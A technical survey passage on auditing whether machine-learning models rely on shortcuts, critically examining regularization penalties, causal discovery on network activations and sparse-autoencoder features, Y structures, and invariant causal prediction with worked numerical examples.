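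- Known concepts (C), which experts know to be causes of Y, such as a bird's beak when the task is to tell seabirds from landbirds.
- Unknown concepts (U), which also cause Y but come from a pretrained network without names.
- Shortcuts (S), such as the colour of the background, which come mixed in with U.

An ideal model would give S no weight, but the developer can't tell S from U. In the table, c stands for the weights on known concepts and b for all the other weights. ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in b, and ‖b‖₂² is the sum of their squares.

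| Penalty | Term added to the loss, multiplied by a chosen strength |
|---|---|
| L1 (lasso) | ‖b‖₁ |
| L2 (ridge) | ‖b‖₂² |
| EYE (expert yielded estimates) | ‖b‖₁ + √(‖b‖₁² + ‖c‖₂²) |
| Causal | Each squared weight divided by the probability that its feature causes Y, summed |
| Causal-effect | Each squared weight divided by the size of its feature's estimated effect on Y, summed |

Hong and colleagues' first proposition is that L2 and the two causal penalties never increase the weight on a shortcut, while L1 and EYE may. For L1, they assume that U and S are exact copies, so only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. An unpenalized fit might then split that sum equally, while an L1 fit might put it all on S. But the L1 penalty is the same for every split without negative weights, so L1 favours neither U nor S in this case. It does favour a shortcut when S summarizes several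 causes at once, because one weight on S can then incur a smaller penalty than several weights on U, as with F above.

The claim about L2 isn't true in general. Suppose Y is C plus noise, as in the running example, but the developer doesn't know that C is a cause, so the penalty applies to both C and S. With unlimited data and no penalty, C gets a weight of 1 and S gets 0. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, S gets λ/(1 + 3λ + λ²), which rises to 0.2 at λ = 1 and then falls. L2 spreads weight across correlated features because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. The published proof shows that certain combinations of the weights shrink, which doesn't imply that each weight shrinks. An L1 penalty would leave S's weight at zero here if both features had variance 1.

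Bombari and Mondelli prove a similar result for linear regression with many features. Without a penalty, the average correlational reliance is zero. Strengthening an L2 penalty increases it, up to a point. If there is enough data and the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still growing. Tuning the penalty for ordinary accuracy would therefore make the model rely on the spurious feature. They also show that a very wide network whose first layer is random and fixed can behave as if it had an L2 penalty.

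### What the penalties did in simulations

Hong and colleagues generated data with Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ and added one shortcut, S, which they replaced with random values in the test data. To measure directly how much a trained linear model relied on S, they intervened on it, feeding the model 100 random values of S and taking the standard deviation of its outputs.

| Shortcut in the training data | Penalties that removed the reliance |
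|---|---|
| S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ | All those tested |
| S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ | Causal-effect only |
| S = Y + noise of variance 1 | Causal-effect only |

The tests covered four of the five penalties, leaving out the causal penalty because it closely resembles the causal-effect penalty and the data needed to set its weights aren't public.

In the first row, the model can move weight from S to the known concepts, whose weights L1 and L2 don't penalize. In the second row, Y equals 4C₁ + S exactly. When every feature is rescaled to variance 1, the L1 penalty is 3 for predicting through U₁ and U₂ and 2.3 for predicting through S, so L1 moves all the weight to S. L2 leaves about half of it on S.

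The failures in the third row are harder to explain. C and U determine Y exactly in these equations, so the best unpenalized fit gives the noisy copy no weight. Training probably stopped before the model reached that fit.

The causal-effect penalty succeeded because Hong and colleagues specified in advance which feature was the shortcut. They set its effect to 0.001 and every other feature's effect to 1, which made the penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times heavier. They did this to study the penalty separately from errors in estimating effects, but a developer who already knew which feature was the shortcut could delete it.

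Another simulation varied the correlation between a shortcut and an unknown concept. These are some of the mean squared errors on test data:

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

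Hong and colleagues conclude that regularization works less well as this correlation rises. That is true of L2 and EYE, but L1 worked perfectly in every row but the last. L2 did worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above, which is hard to reconcile with their first proposition.

They also recommend standardizing the data, which means rescaling each variable to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the shortcut is S = δ₁C + δ₂U, with both coefficients positive, and L1 applies to all three weights. They show that L1 then removes the shortcut if δ₁ + δ₂ is at most 1, which is essentially the irrepresentable condition, and they say that standardizing guarantees this. But if C and U are independent and all three variables have variance 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Two equal coefficients would then be 0.71 each and sum to 1.41, so L1 would favour the shortcut.

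These results are for linear models. When Hong and colleagues penalized the first layer of a small neural network, the penalties failed even for the shortcut built from known concepts. Later layers can amplify an input that has a small first-layer weight, so small weights there don't guarantee a small effect on the output.

### Real datasets, and causes that penalties suppress

Hong and colleagues then used three real datasets with shortcuts they had constructed:

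- **Colored-MNIST:** The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the answer in training and is reversed in the test. A suitable penalty reduced the reliance on colour.
- **MNLI:** The task is to tell entailment from contradiction. Negation words go with contradiction in training and with entailment in the test. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the reliance on negation but also made the predictions worse.
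- **Intensive-care records:** The task is to predict how long a patient stays. Ten artificial shortcuts, generated from the length of stay, are random in the test. The penalties had difficulty removing them.

The success with colour depended on known concepts from a network trained on digits with random colours, so these concepts already contained a solution without the shortcut. A developer would rarely have such data, and one who did could use that network instead. For the hospital records, Hong and colleagues counted a variable as a known concept if its correlation with length of stay exceeded 0.1, but such a correlation doesn't establish that the variable affects length of stay.

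The penalties also suppressed real causes. In the simulation where S summarized the unknown concepts, L1 and EYE pushed the weights on those concepts close to zero. In Colored-MNIST and MNLI, every penalty except the causal-effect penalty pushed the weights on the unknown concepts towards zero, while the weights on the shortcuts still varied. A zero weight in a penalized model therefore doesn't show that the feature has no effect on the target.

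### Using a causal graph to choose what to penalize

Some penalties use causal discovery to decide which features to discourage. An early example is CASTLE, which builds on NOTEARS. In *Adaptive-CaRe*, Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026) describe CASTLE as learning a causal graph while it learns to predict the target and to reconstruct the features from their causes in that graph. They argue that the reconstruction task can hurt prediction when the graph is wrong, and that CASTLE inherits NOTEARS's assumption of no hidden common causes.

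Their own method, Adaptive-CaRe, learns the graph first:

1. Run FCI on the features and the target.
2. Exempt every feature whose edge to Y is →, o→ or ↔.
3. For every other feature, multiply its value by the slope of the model's output with respect to it, and add the average absolute result to the loss.

The exemption for ↔ lets the model freely use features that share a hidden cause with the target but don't affect it. Bhasker and colleagues allow this because such features help prediction, so the method isn't meant to remove all reliance on correlations.

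They tested it on simulated patients with two causes of a disease, a symptom of the disease, a spurious feature and pure noise. The spurious feature followed the disease in training and was random in the test. The scores are median F1 over three simulated datasets:

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression on the features FCI selected | 0.75 | 0.75 |
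| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Neural network with weight decay (an L2 penalty) | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| CASTLE | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Neural network with Adaptive-CaRe | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Adaptive-CaRe had a much better test score than CASTLE but only matched the network with no penalty. Even so, SHAP scores suggested that it had shifted the network toward relying on the two causes.

One likely reason is that Adaptive-CaRe also penalized the symptom, which is a reliable sign of the disease even though it is an effect and not a cause. The symptom averages 2 in sick patients and −2 in healthy ones, with variance 1, in both the training and test data. Predicting disease whenever the symptom is above zero would be right about 98% of the time in both.

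A second test used 100 simulated cases from a standard model of patient monitoring, with high blood pressure as the target. At a penalty strength of 1, the Adaptive-CaRe network relied mainly on the two true causes, cardiac output and the resistance of the blood vessels, but its median F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network with weight decay and early stopping. Reducing the strength to 0.01 raised Adaptive-CaRe's score to 0.67, but the network then also used features such as heart rate. Adaptive-CaRe also doesn't avoid the computation that causal discovery requires, because it has to run FCI before training.

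### Penalizing relationships that change

Invariant risk minimization uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, instead of a graph. It searches for a representation of the input for which the same final predictor is best in every environment. In practice, it penalizes a model if rescaling its output by a constant would reduce its error in any environment.

Suppose S has its usual link to C in one hospital, and the same variance but no link to C in another. The best multiplier for model A, which outputs 0.5C + 0.5S, is 0.8 in the first hospital and 0.67 in the second. For model B, which outputs C, the best multiplier is 1 in both, so only A is penalized. The method needs environments that differ in the right way, because it can't rule out a shortcut that works equally well in all of them.

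An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, applies the same idea to feature selection by looking for features that, once known, make the target's distribution the same in every environment. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, compared it with lasso on 12 datasets to which they had added shifts between environments. Both methods selected the same number of features for the same kind of simple model. Lasso did slightly worse on all 12. Its F1 scores were 0.02 to 0.03 lower on the six classification tasks, and its mean squared errors were 8–12% higher on nearly all of the six regression tasks.

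This is some evidence that lasso can choose features that predict well under moderate shifts while using little compute. It doesn't show that either method found the causes, because the comparison measured only prediction error.

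## Do the assumptions hold for a network's activations?

Causal discovery and sparse regression both need features that vary at least partly on their own. Bird attributes and patient records usually do, but activations often don't, because each layer, as Joshi and colleagues define it, is a function of the previous layer with no noise term. A table of activations may therefore contain variables that are exact functions of one another, which violates the faithfulness assumption that PC makes.

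### Exact functions and exact copies

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) includes an example with three variables, X → A → Ŷ, where A is an exact function of X. Given X, A is constant and therefore independent of Ŷ. X and Ŷ are also independent given A, as the graph implies. PC needs only one separating set to delete an edge, so it deletes both A – Ŷ and X – Ŷ, leaving the output unconnected.

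Copies cause the same failure. Let C have variance 1, let D be an exact copy of C, and let the output be C plus noise of variance 1, where the noise stands for everything else that feeds the output. Only C feeds the output, but C and D both have a correlation of 0.71 with it. Given D, C carries no further information about the output, and given C, neither does D. PC deletes both edges and reports no reliance on either. (Software may not get that far, because the formula for the partial correlation becomes 0/0.)

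GES is also at risk. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) explains that PC and GES both depend on a part of faithfulness that exact relations can break. For the copy, a score-based method would at least keep one edge into the output, since a graph without any fits badly. But the graphs with C → Ŷ and D → Ŷ tie, because they fit equally well and have the same number of edges. C also explains all of D's variance, and the BIC score breaks down when no variance is left unexplained, according to the *DGES* page in the documentation for the causal-learn software library.

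Two ablations answer the question. Setting C to zero while holding D fixed changes the output by the value of C, but setting D to zero while holding C fixed doesn't change the output. If D is computed from C, the first ablation has to restore D's original value, which is easy.

### Copies that are almost exact

Adding a little noise to the copy restores faithfulness in theory. If D is C plus noise of variance 0.01, the variance of C given D is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Call this v, and let τ be the variance of the output that doesn't come from C. The partial correlation of C and the output given D is then

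√(v / (v + τ))

which is about 0.10 when τ = 1. The table gives the number of samples that a test at the 5% level needs in order to detect the dependence 80% of the time:

| Noise variance in the copy | Share of the output's variance due to C | Partial correlation | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.10 | 800 |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 0.010 | 78,500 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.010 | 78,500 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.001 | 7.8 million |

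The lower rows are probably more typical of a large network, where thousands of activations contribute to the output and few of them explain half of it. With too few samples, PC usually deletes the true edge along with the false one, while the two ablations need no more inputs than before.

Leaving activations out of the table also makes the relations less exact, because the missing activations act as noise. For example, a few dozen features from one layer don't determine the output. This restores faithfulness but usually violates causal sufficiency, since the missing activations tend to affect several of the listed ones.

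### Algorithms built for exact relations

Some algorithms replace faithfulness with the assumption that the graphs in the true equivalence class have fewer edges than any others that satisfy the Markov condition. *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (2013) introduced a method based on this assumption and proved that the assumption is weaker than one form of faithfulness.

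Suppose A = B₁ + B₂ exactly, where B₁ and B₂ are independent, and the output Ŷ is A plus noise. PC first deletes the edges from B₁ and B₂ to Ŷ, because A separates them from it. It then deletes the edge from A to Ŷ, because B₁ and B₂ together determine A. An exhaustive search for the sparsest graph avoids this mistake, because the true graph (B₁ → A ← B₂ and A → Ŷ) has three edges, while the graph in which B₁ and B₂ feed Ŷ directly has four. Sparsity can't identify the true graph when one feature is an exact copy of another, because the two candidate graphs are equally sparse.

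Exhaustive search is feasible only for small graphs. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, limit it to where it is needed. Their algorithm, DGES, has three phases:

1. Find the smallest groups of variables in which the others determine one member exactly.
2. Run a version of GES that disregards any independence that arises only because the conditioning variables fix one of the pair. This leaves some unnecessary edges.
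3. Search exhaustively over those groups and their neighbours to remove the unnecessary edges.

DGES works for linear and nonlinear relations, but it assumes causal sufficiency. It saves time only when few variables are exact functions of others. If the table contains complete layers, every activation after the first layer is an exact function of earlier ones, so the third phase of DGES has to search almost the whole table.

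*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) allows exact relations and hidden common causes together, and gives the conditions under which the data determine a unique graph. One condition is that each effect contain some source of variation that its direct cause lacks. A meets this condition because it contains B₂'s variation as well as B₁'s, but D doesn't because it is only a copy. Yang and colleagues note that if there are only two variables and one determines the other, their method can't find the direction. The method also requires linear effects, which most networks don't have.

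Exact relations can help when the graph is already known. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, showed that knowing that some variables are exact functions of their direct causes can make it possible to calculate effects that would otherwise be undetermined. A developer already knows a network's connections, so exactness is a problem only for someone trying to infer the connections from correlations.

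### Choosing the variables

Single neurons are poor variables for a causal graph. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron contributes to many concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts, but they introduce new problems.

The features an autoencoder learns aren't unique, because another sparse set may rebuild the activations equally well. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that automated interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. The features also change with the autoencoder's size. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder represents one broad concept by several narrow features. A causal graph that contains "dog" at one size might instead contain "corgi" and "greyhound"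 at a larger size, with different edges.

Features also overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) models each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, raising the first feature by 1 also raises the measured value of the second by 0.3. So even an intervention on a feature may change more than that feature. Miller and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, then fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B around it. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a word problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer. The penalty made such edits more isolated without reducing accuracy in arithmetic. But the fine-tuning changed the model, so the method cannot be used to audit the original.

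Near-copies can be merged into one variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) treats a group of numbers as one variable and points out that faithfulness can hold between groups even when it fails within them. If C and D are merged, PC correctly finds that the output depends on the merged variable. The merged graph can't show which of the two the model uses, but the correlations couldn't show that either.

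### What causal representation learning can identify

Causal representation learning studies when the hidden variables that produced a dataset can be identified from the data. Without further assumptions, they generally can't be. Suppose two concepts, c₁ and c₂, are independent normal variables with variance 1. Then (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2 are also independent normal variables with variance 1. Both pairs can produce the same activations, so no amount of data is enough to determine which pair did.

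More informative data can resolve the ambiguity. According to Joshi and colleagues, recovering both the concepts and the graph that connects them usually requires data collected under several interventions on the concepts. Pairs of texts can also help. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, and many pairs differ only in c₁, the differences between the paired activations all lie along the direction for c₁. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, a method that uses pairs in which an unknown number of concepts change. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

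These guarantees cover only what the activations contain. Showing that the model uses a recovered concept would still require changing that concept and running the model.

### Graphs learned from activations

In an early attempt, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) trained autoencoders at three or four depths of several image classifiers to compress the activations into concepts that people could recognize. They took the causal graph from the network's own structure instead of using causal discovery, so every concept depended on all the concepts one level earlier. They then deleted each concept at random with probability 0.1, recorded the effects at later levels, and fitted the graph's probabilities to the results.

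In a network trained on pictures of pedestrians, a concept that resembled a person's outline had an estimated average effect of 0.097 on the classification probability, compared with 0.0007 for a concept for feet. These estimates are rough because Harradon and colleagues reduced each concept to two levels, but they come from interventions in the network.

Random deletions also solve the problem of exact copies. If C and D each had an independent 10% chance of deletion, they would differ in 18% of runs. The partial correlation of C and the output given D would be about 0.38, and about 50 runs would usually be enough to detect it. D would still have no partial correlation with the output given C, so PC could find the right graph.

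Later work has tried to learn the edges themselves. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the concepts at each token (a word or part of a word) as

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + noise

The B matrices hold the effects of concepts at earlier tokens, and M holds the effects of concepts at the same token. The activations are a linear function of zₜ. Training minimizes the error in rebuilding the activations, plus one L1 penalty on the noise and another on B and M. Song and colleagues proved that the concepts and the graph are identifiable under four assumptions. Two of these are that connections are sparse and that any two concepts linked at the same token have different causes at the previous token.

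The theorem also assumes that the concepts have a smooth probability density that is above zero everywhere. Text can't satisfy this exactly because there are only finitely many texts of a given length, so the activations take finitely many values and have no density. The theorem may still be a useful guide, but it doesn't guarantee that a graph learned from a language model is correct.

Song and colleagues tested the method in three ways:

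- **Simulated data:** With up to 1,024 concepts, the recovered concepts had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200. The simulations followed the method's own linear equations, and in the smaller test the researchers imposed the causal order of concepts within a token, so that test couldn't show whether the method finds those directions.
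- **Known text patterns:** In legal documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED", the method should find an edge between the two concepts. The score was the edge's coefficient divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. It was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary autoencoder features. For XML files the scores were 8.63 and 0.94, and for emails 2.66 and 0.74.
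- **A real model:** They used 50 million tokens of text and the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 3,072 concepts and delays of up to 20 tokens. The edges included one from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81.

The scores in the second test are hard to compare because the L1 penalty alone can raise them. In a matrix where 1% of the coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0, every nonzero coefficient scores about 10, whether or not the edge is real. The concepts in the third test are also less clear than the edges suggest. Song and colleagues named them by reading the texts that activated them. In their examples, concept 2592 appears as geographical locations, as "decision" and "observance", and as "research", "magazine" and "module".

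A more basic problem is that all these concepts come from one layer. A language model computes each layer from the layer below, at the current and earlier tokens, so activations in the same layer don't affect one another. While the text stays the same, deleting the "appeals" concept can't change the "affirmed" concept in the same layer, even at a later token. So every edge in B and M has a true effect of zero when the model reads a fixed text, as it did here. The edges may describe how legal documents are written, or what earlier layers have computed. They could also describe effects when the model writes its own text, because a change at one token can alter the next word, which the model then reads. Song and colleagues didn't test this by deleting a concept while the model was writing.

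### Work from 2026

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) also learned graphs within one layer. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests, trained an autoencoder on layer 12, and kept the 64 most active features. They then used a method similar to NOTEARS to select between 226 and 260 of the 4,032 possible arrows for each test.

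Meherab and colleagues evaluated each graph by calculating how setting features to zero would affect the features downstream. They used the fitted linear equations without rerunning GPT-2, so the evaluation doesn't test interventions on the model itself. Features with many outgoing arrows had on average 5.65 times the effect of random features, with each ratio capped at 10. Zeroing feature i changes feature j by i's activation times the weight of the arrow from i to j, so the score measures the size of weights that the method itself produced. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many random features had no outgoing arrows and therefore no effect. A graph could score high even if none of its arrows exists in GPT-2.

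Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, address false edges more carefully. They warn that features can seem related because they are active together, point in similar directions or duplicate each other, so their method compares whole sets of candidate parents for each feature. It accepts a set only if the parents are usually active when the child is and together resemble it, but the child still adds something beyond them. The method recovered every parent set in a toy model with a known graph. But an arrow in their graph means that one concept is broader than another, not that changing one would change the other. They also added and deleted single features in a language model, which had stronger effects than doing the same with ordinary autoencoder features, but these experiments didn't test the arrows between features.

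*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a proper check. Its graph links autoencoder features, out of 16,384 per layer, that tend to be active together. The researchers then deleted whole connected groups of features while the language model was running and measured the change in its next-word predictions. This can show that the model relies on a group, but not that any particular edge in it is real.

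Testing individual edges would take features from two adjacent layers:

1. Pick arrows from the learned graph that run from the earlier layer to the later one, and an equal number of pairs that the graph leaves unconnected.
2. On new inputs, change the first feature of each pair by a fixed amount, hold the other features in its layer at their recorded values, and let the network compute the next layer.
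3. Compare the change in the second feature with the weight of the arrow, or with zero if there is no arrow.

If the graph is right, changing the first variable in a connected pair should change the second by about the predicted amount, while in an unconnected pair the second should hardly change. To test whether the model relies on a feature, the second variable would be the model's output. Changing one feature also shows how every feature in the later layer responds, so with 3,072 features in each layer, 3,072 runs per input would measure all 9.4 million possible effects directly.

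## Hidden common causes in the feature list and in the training data

The pixels of an X-ray determine a network's output, so nothing confounds the two, as Sani and colleagues point out. If X is the whole image, then p(Ŷ | X = x), the distribution of outputs when we observe image x, equals p(Ŷ | do(X = x)), the distribution when we set the input to x.

Replacing the pixels with a short list of features can introduce confounding. Suppose Model B outputs C and does not use S, which is C plus noise. There is no hidden common cause if the list contains both C and S, but if the auditor leaves out C, it becomes a hidden common cause of S and the output, even though the images and the model are unchanged. An omitted feature confounds the audit only if the model uses it and it is related to a listed feature.

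### Patterns that settle an edge

Let C be the severity of a lung disease, which is missing from the feature list, and let S be a score for the style of the laterality marker. C and S are related because sicker patients are imaged on a portable machine that uses different markers. If the table contains only S and the model's output Ŷ, the data can't show whether the marker affects the output. Model B's output has a correlation of 0.71 with S. A model that outputs 0.5S plus unrelated noise of variance 0.5 would produce the same joint distribution of S and Ŷ, and that model does rely on the marker.

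A third variable can help. Suppose the technicians also differ in the markers they use, and that this accounts for half of the noise variance in S. Let W be the technician's usual style, which has nothing to do with the patient's disease. W has a correlation of 0.5 with S, and its relation to the output depends on the model:

| Model | Correlation of W and output | Partial correlation given S | What the tests settle |
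|---|---|---|---|
| B: C | 0 | −0.58 | The marker is not a cause |
| 0.5S + noise | 0.35 | 0 | The marker is a cause, if it can't affect W |
| A: 0.5C + 0.5S | 0.32 | −0.58 | Nothing |

In the first row, W affects the marker but is unrelated to the output. If the marker affected the output, W would too, unless another effect cancelled it exactly. If we assume faithfulness, which rules out such cancellation, the marker can't be a cause. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) call this arrangement a V structure in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, and note that it supports negative conclusions even when there may be hidden confounders. In the shapes study, the horizontal bar served as W and showed that the rectangle wasn't a cause.

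The second row uses a rule called Local Causal Discovery (LCD), which Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022) state in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*. The rule requires a variable W that the other variables can't affect. If W and the output are related but become independent once S is known, then S causes the output and shares no hidden common cause with it.

If the auditor doesn't know that S can't affect W, they need a second variable. In a Y structure, two independent variables are both related to S and both independent of the output given S, which shows that S is an unconfounded cause of the output. Diagrams often show the two variables as causes of S, but *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) explains that they may only share hidden causes with S.

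The third row is the most troublesome because many shortcut models resemble model A, which uses both the real sign of disease and a marker correlated with it. When the real sign is missing from the list, conditioning on the marker makes W informative about the missing sign, and therefore about the output, so no Y structure can form around the marker. The auditor could still conclude that the marker affects the output by assuming that technicians affect the image only through their markers, but that assumption would be wrong if they also used different exposure settings.

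### How often the patterns appear

Mooij and Cremers, in *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms*, searched for Y structures in simulated linear systems, with 3,000 cases for each. They tested 100 random systems of each size and counted the pairs in which one variable affects the other, directly or indirectly:

| Variables per system | True cause-effect pairs | Pairs the search reported | Reported pairs that were right |
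|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 29 | 27 |
| 50 | 22,620 | 4,834 | 2,486 |

With ten variables, the search was reliable but found only 1.3% of the causal pairs. With 50 variables, it found 11%, but about half of the pairs it reported were wrong. Random guessing would have been right 9% of the time, so the search did find real information. But its predictions of the effects of interventions had a larger average error (0.92) than predicting that no intervention has any effect (0.85).

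Mooij and Cremers attribute these errors to weak dependences that the tests mistake for independence. An audit is somewhat easier because the output can't cause any feature, which rules out many graphs in advance. But an auditor who picks 20 features for their medical interest has no particular reason to include variables like W. Variables such as the technician, the machine and the time of day may be more useful here than another medical finding.

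PC, GES and NOTEARS assume that no common cause is missing from the data. With unlimited data on W, the marker and model B's output, all three would return W → marker ← output, in which the output changes the marker. If arrows out of the output are forbidden, the best-fitting graph instead has false arrows into the output from both the marker and W, with weights of 2/3 and −2/3. FCI, with the same restriction, correctly returns marker ↔ output.

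### Joining a training-data graph to a test of reliance

A graph learned from the training data is the same for models A and B, so it can't show what either relies on, but it can help to classify reliance that the auditor has established in another way. If C is now on the list, the procedure is:

1. Run causal discovery on C, S and Y. PC returns S – C – Y, with no edge between S and Y.
2. Use background knowledge to direct the remaining edges. The marker doesn't affect the disease, and if the radiologist labels the image from the signs of disease, C causes Y.
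3. Raise each feature by 1 in the model's input, hold the other fixed, and record the change in the output.

| Feature | Effect on the label | Change in A's output | Change in B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Cause | 0.5 | 1 |
| S | None | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A's reliance on S is therefore correlational, and model B doesn't rely on S. Step 2 matters because S would still be a cause of Y in the chain S → C → Y.

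If C is missing from the training data, step 3 still works, provided the auditor can edit the marker without changing anything else. But step 1 goes wrong, because S and Y have a correlation of 0.5 and PC would keep an edge between them. Anyone who read the edge as S → Y would then classify A's reliance on the marker as reliance on a cause. If we specified that the label can't affect the marker, FCI would return S o→ Y, which correctly leaves open whether the marker causes the label.

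Measuring the confounder doesn't always help. Normally one would compare cases in which it has the same value. But in the COVID-19 images that DeGrave and colleagues studied, positives and negatives came from different sources, so there were no positives and negatives from the same source to compare.

Another approach is to force the model to follow a causal graph. Russo and Toni, in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, start with CASTLE, which learns a graph while it trains a network. Experts inspect the graph and delete arrows they consider wrong. The method then sets the matching input weights to zero and continues training. A feature with no arrow into the target then can't affect the prediction, so the auditor doesn't need to test for reliance on it. The method still relies on the learned graph and the experts to identify the right features. If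 a hidden confounder makes S look like a cause of Y and no expert objects, the network may still use S.

### Targets that cause their features

When the label comes from a biopsy or blood test, the disease causes the signs in the image, so if we treated every feature that doesn't cause the disease as a shortcut, we would reject a good model. It is more useful to separate effects of the disease from features that only share a cause with it. Fluid in the lungs might be an effect, while the style of a marker might depend on the hospital, which also determines how many patients have the disease. If the hospital is the only link between marker style and disease, the two are independent within each hospital, while fluid and disease are still related there.

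The causal direction between target and features can also affect how well a learning method works. Slides from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describe a review by Schölkopf and colleagues of semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled inputs to improve a classifier. Unlabelled inputs show how the inputs are distributed. That distribution may carry information about the target if the target causes the inputs, for example because each disease produces its own cluster of images, but there is no general reason to expect this if the inputs cause the target. In the review, none of the published successes involved inputs that caused the target. The reviewers had to judge the direction themselves and counted strongly confounded cases as ones where the target causes the inputs.

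### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, which Malarkkan and colleagues compared with lasso, finds causes by comparing environments such as hospitals. If C directly causes Y, the relation between them should stay the same when other parts of the system change, whereas a correlation that arises in some other way may change too.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a test:

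1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, predict the target from that subset.
2. Reject the subset if the regression coefficients or the distribution of the errors differ significantly between environments.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset that survives.

Suppose the first hospital has the usual C, S and Y. In the second, C has variance 4 instead of 1, and S still has variance 2 but no link to C. Y is C plus noise of variance 1 in both:

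| Subset | Coefficients, hospital 1 | Error variance | Coefficients, hospital 2 | Error variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | Rejected |
| S | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | Rejected |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Survives |
| C and S | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | Survives |

Only C is in both surviving subsets, so the method returns C. An auditor can also use the model's output as the target. With enough data from these two hospitals, the method would return C for model B, and both C and S for model A. The method requires only records, and nobody has to know what differed between the hospitals.

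With a 5% test, the method has at most a 5% chance of reporting any false cause, because the set of true causes passes the test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, every reported feature belongs to that set. This argument doesn't need faithfulness, but it does require that the environments not change how the target responds to its direct causes. The weights of a finished model are fixed, so its output meets this condition if the list includes everything the model uses. Labels may not meet it if, for example, two hospitals define pneumonia differently, or a disease that causes its signs is more common in one of them.

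The guarantee is only against false causes, so it holds even if the method finds nothing. With data from a single environment, the empty set always passes the test, so the method reports no causes. The same happens if the link between S and C is absent in the second hospital but the variance of C is still 1, because Y then has the same distribution in both hospitals. Peters and colleagues proved that in linear models with normal noise, separate interventions on every feature are enough to identify all the direct causes, provided each intervention changes the feature's average or variance in a suitable way.

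A hidden confounder can also stop the standard test from working. If C is missing in the example, the test rejects both remaining subsets, S and the empty set, so the auditor at least learns that an assumption has failed. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test that allows hidden causes of the target, as long as their distribution is the same in every environment. But this test is much harder to compute, because ordinary regression can't find the right coefficients for it.

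Even the standard method may have to check every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a non-trivial invariant linear prediction exists.

### Selection in how the data were collected

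Selection bias arises when the variables under study affect which cases enter the data. Suppose a marker score and a disease score are independent normal variables with variance 1, and an archive keeps only images for which their sum is above zero. Within the archive, the two scores have a correlation of −0.47, even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Selection in the pneumonia study was similar, because its controls came from images with no findings.

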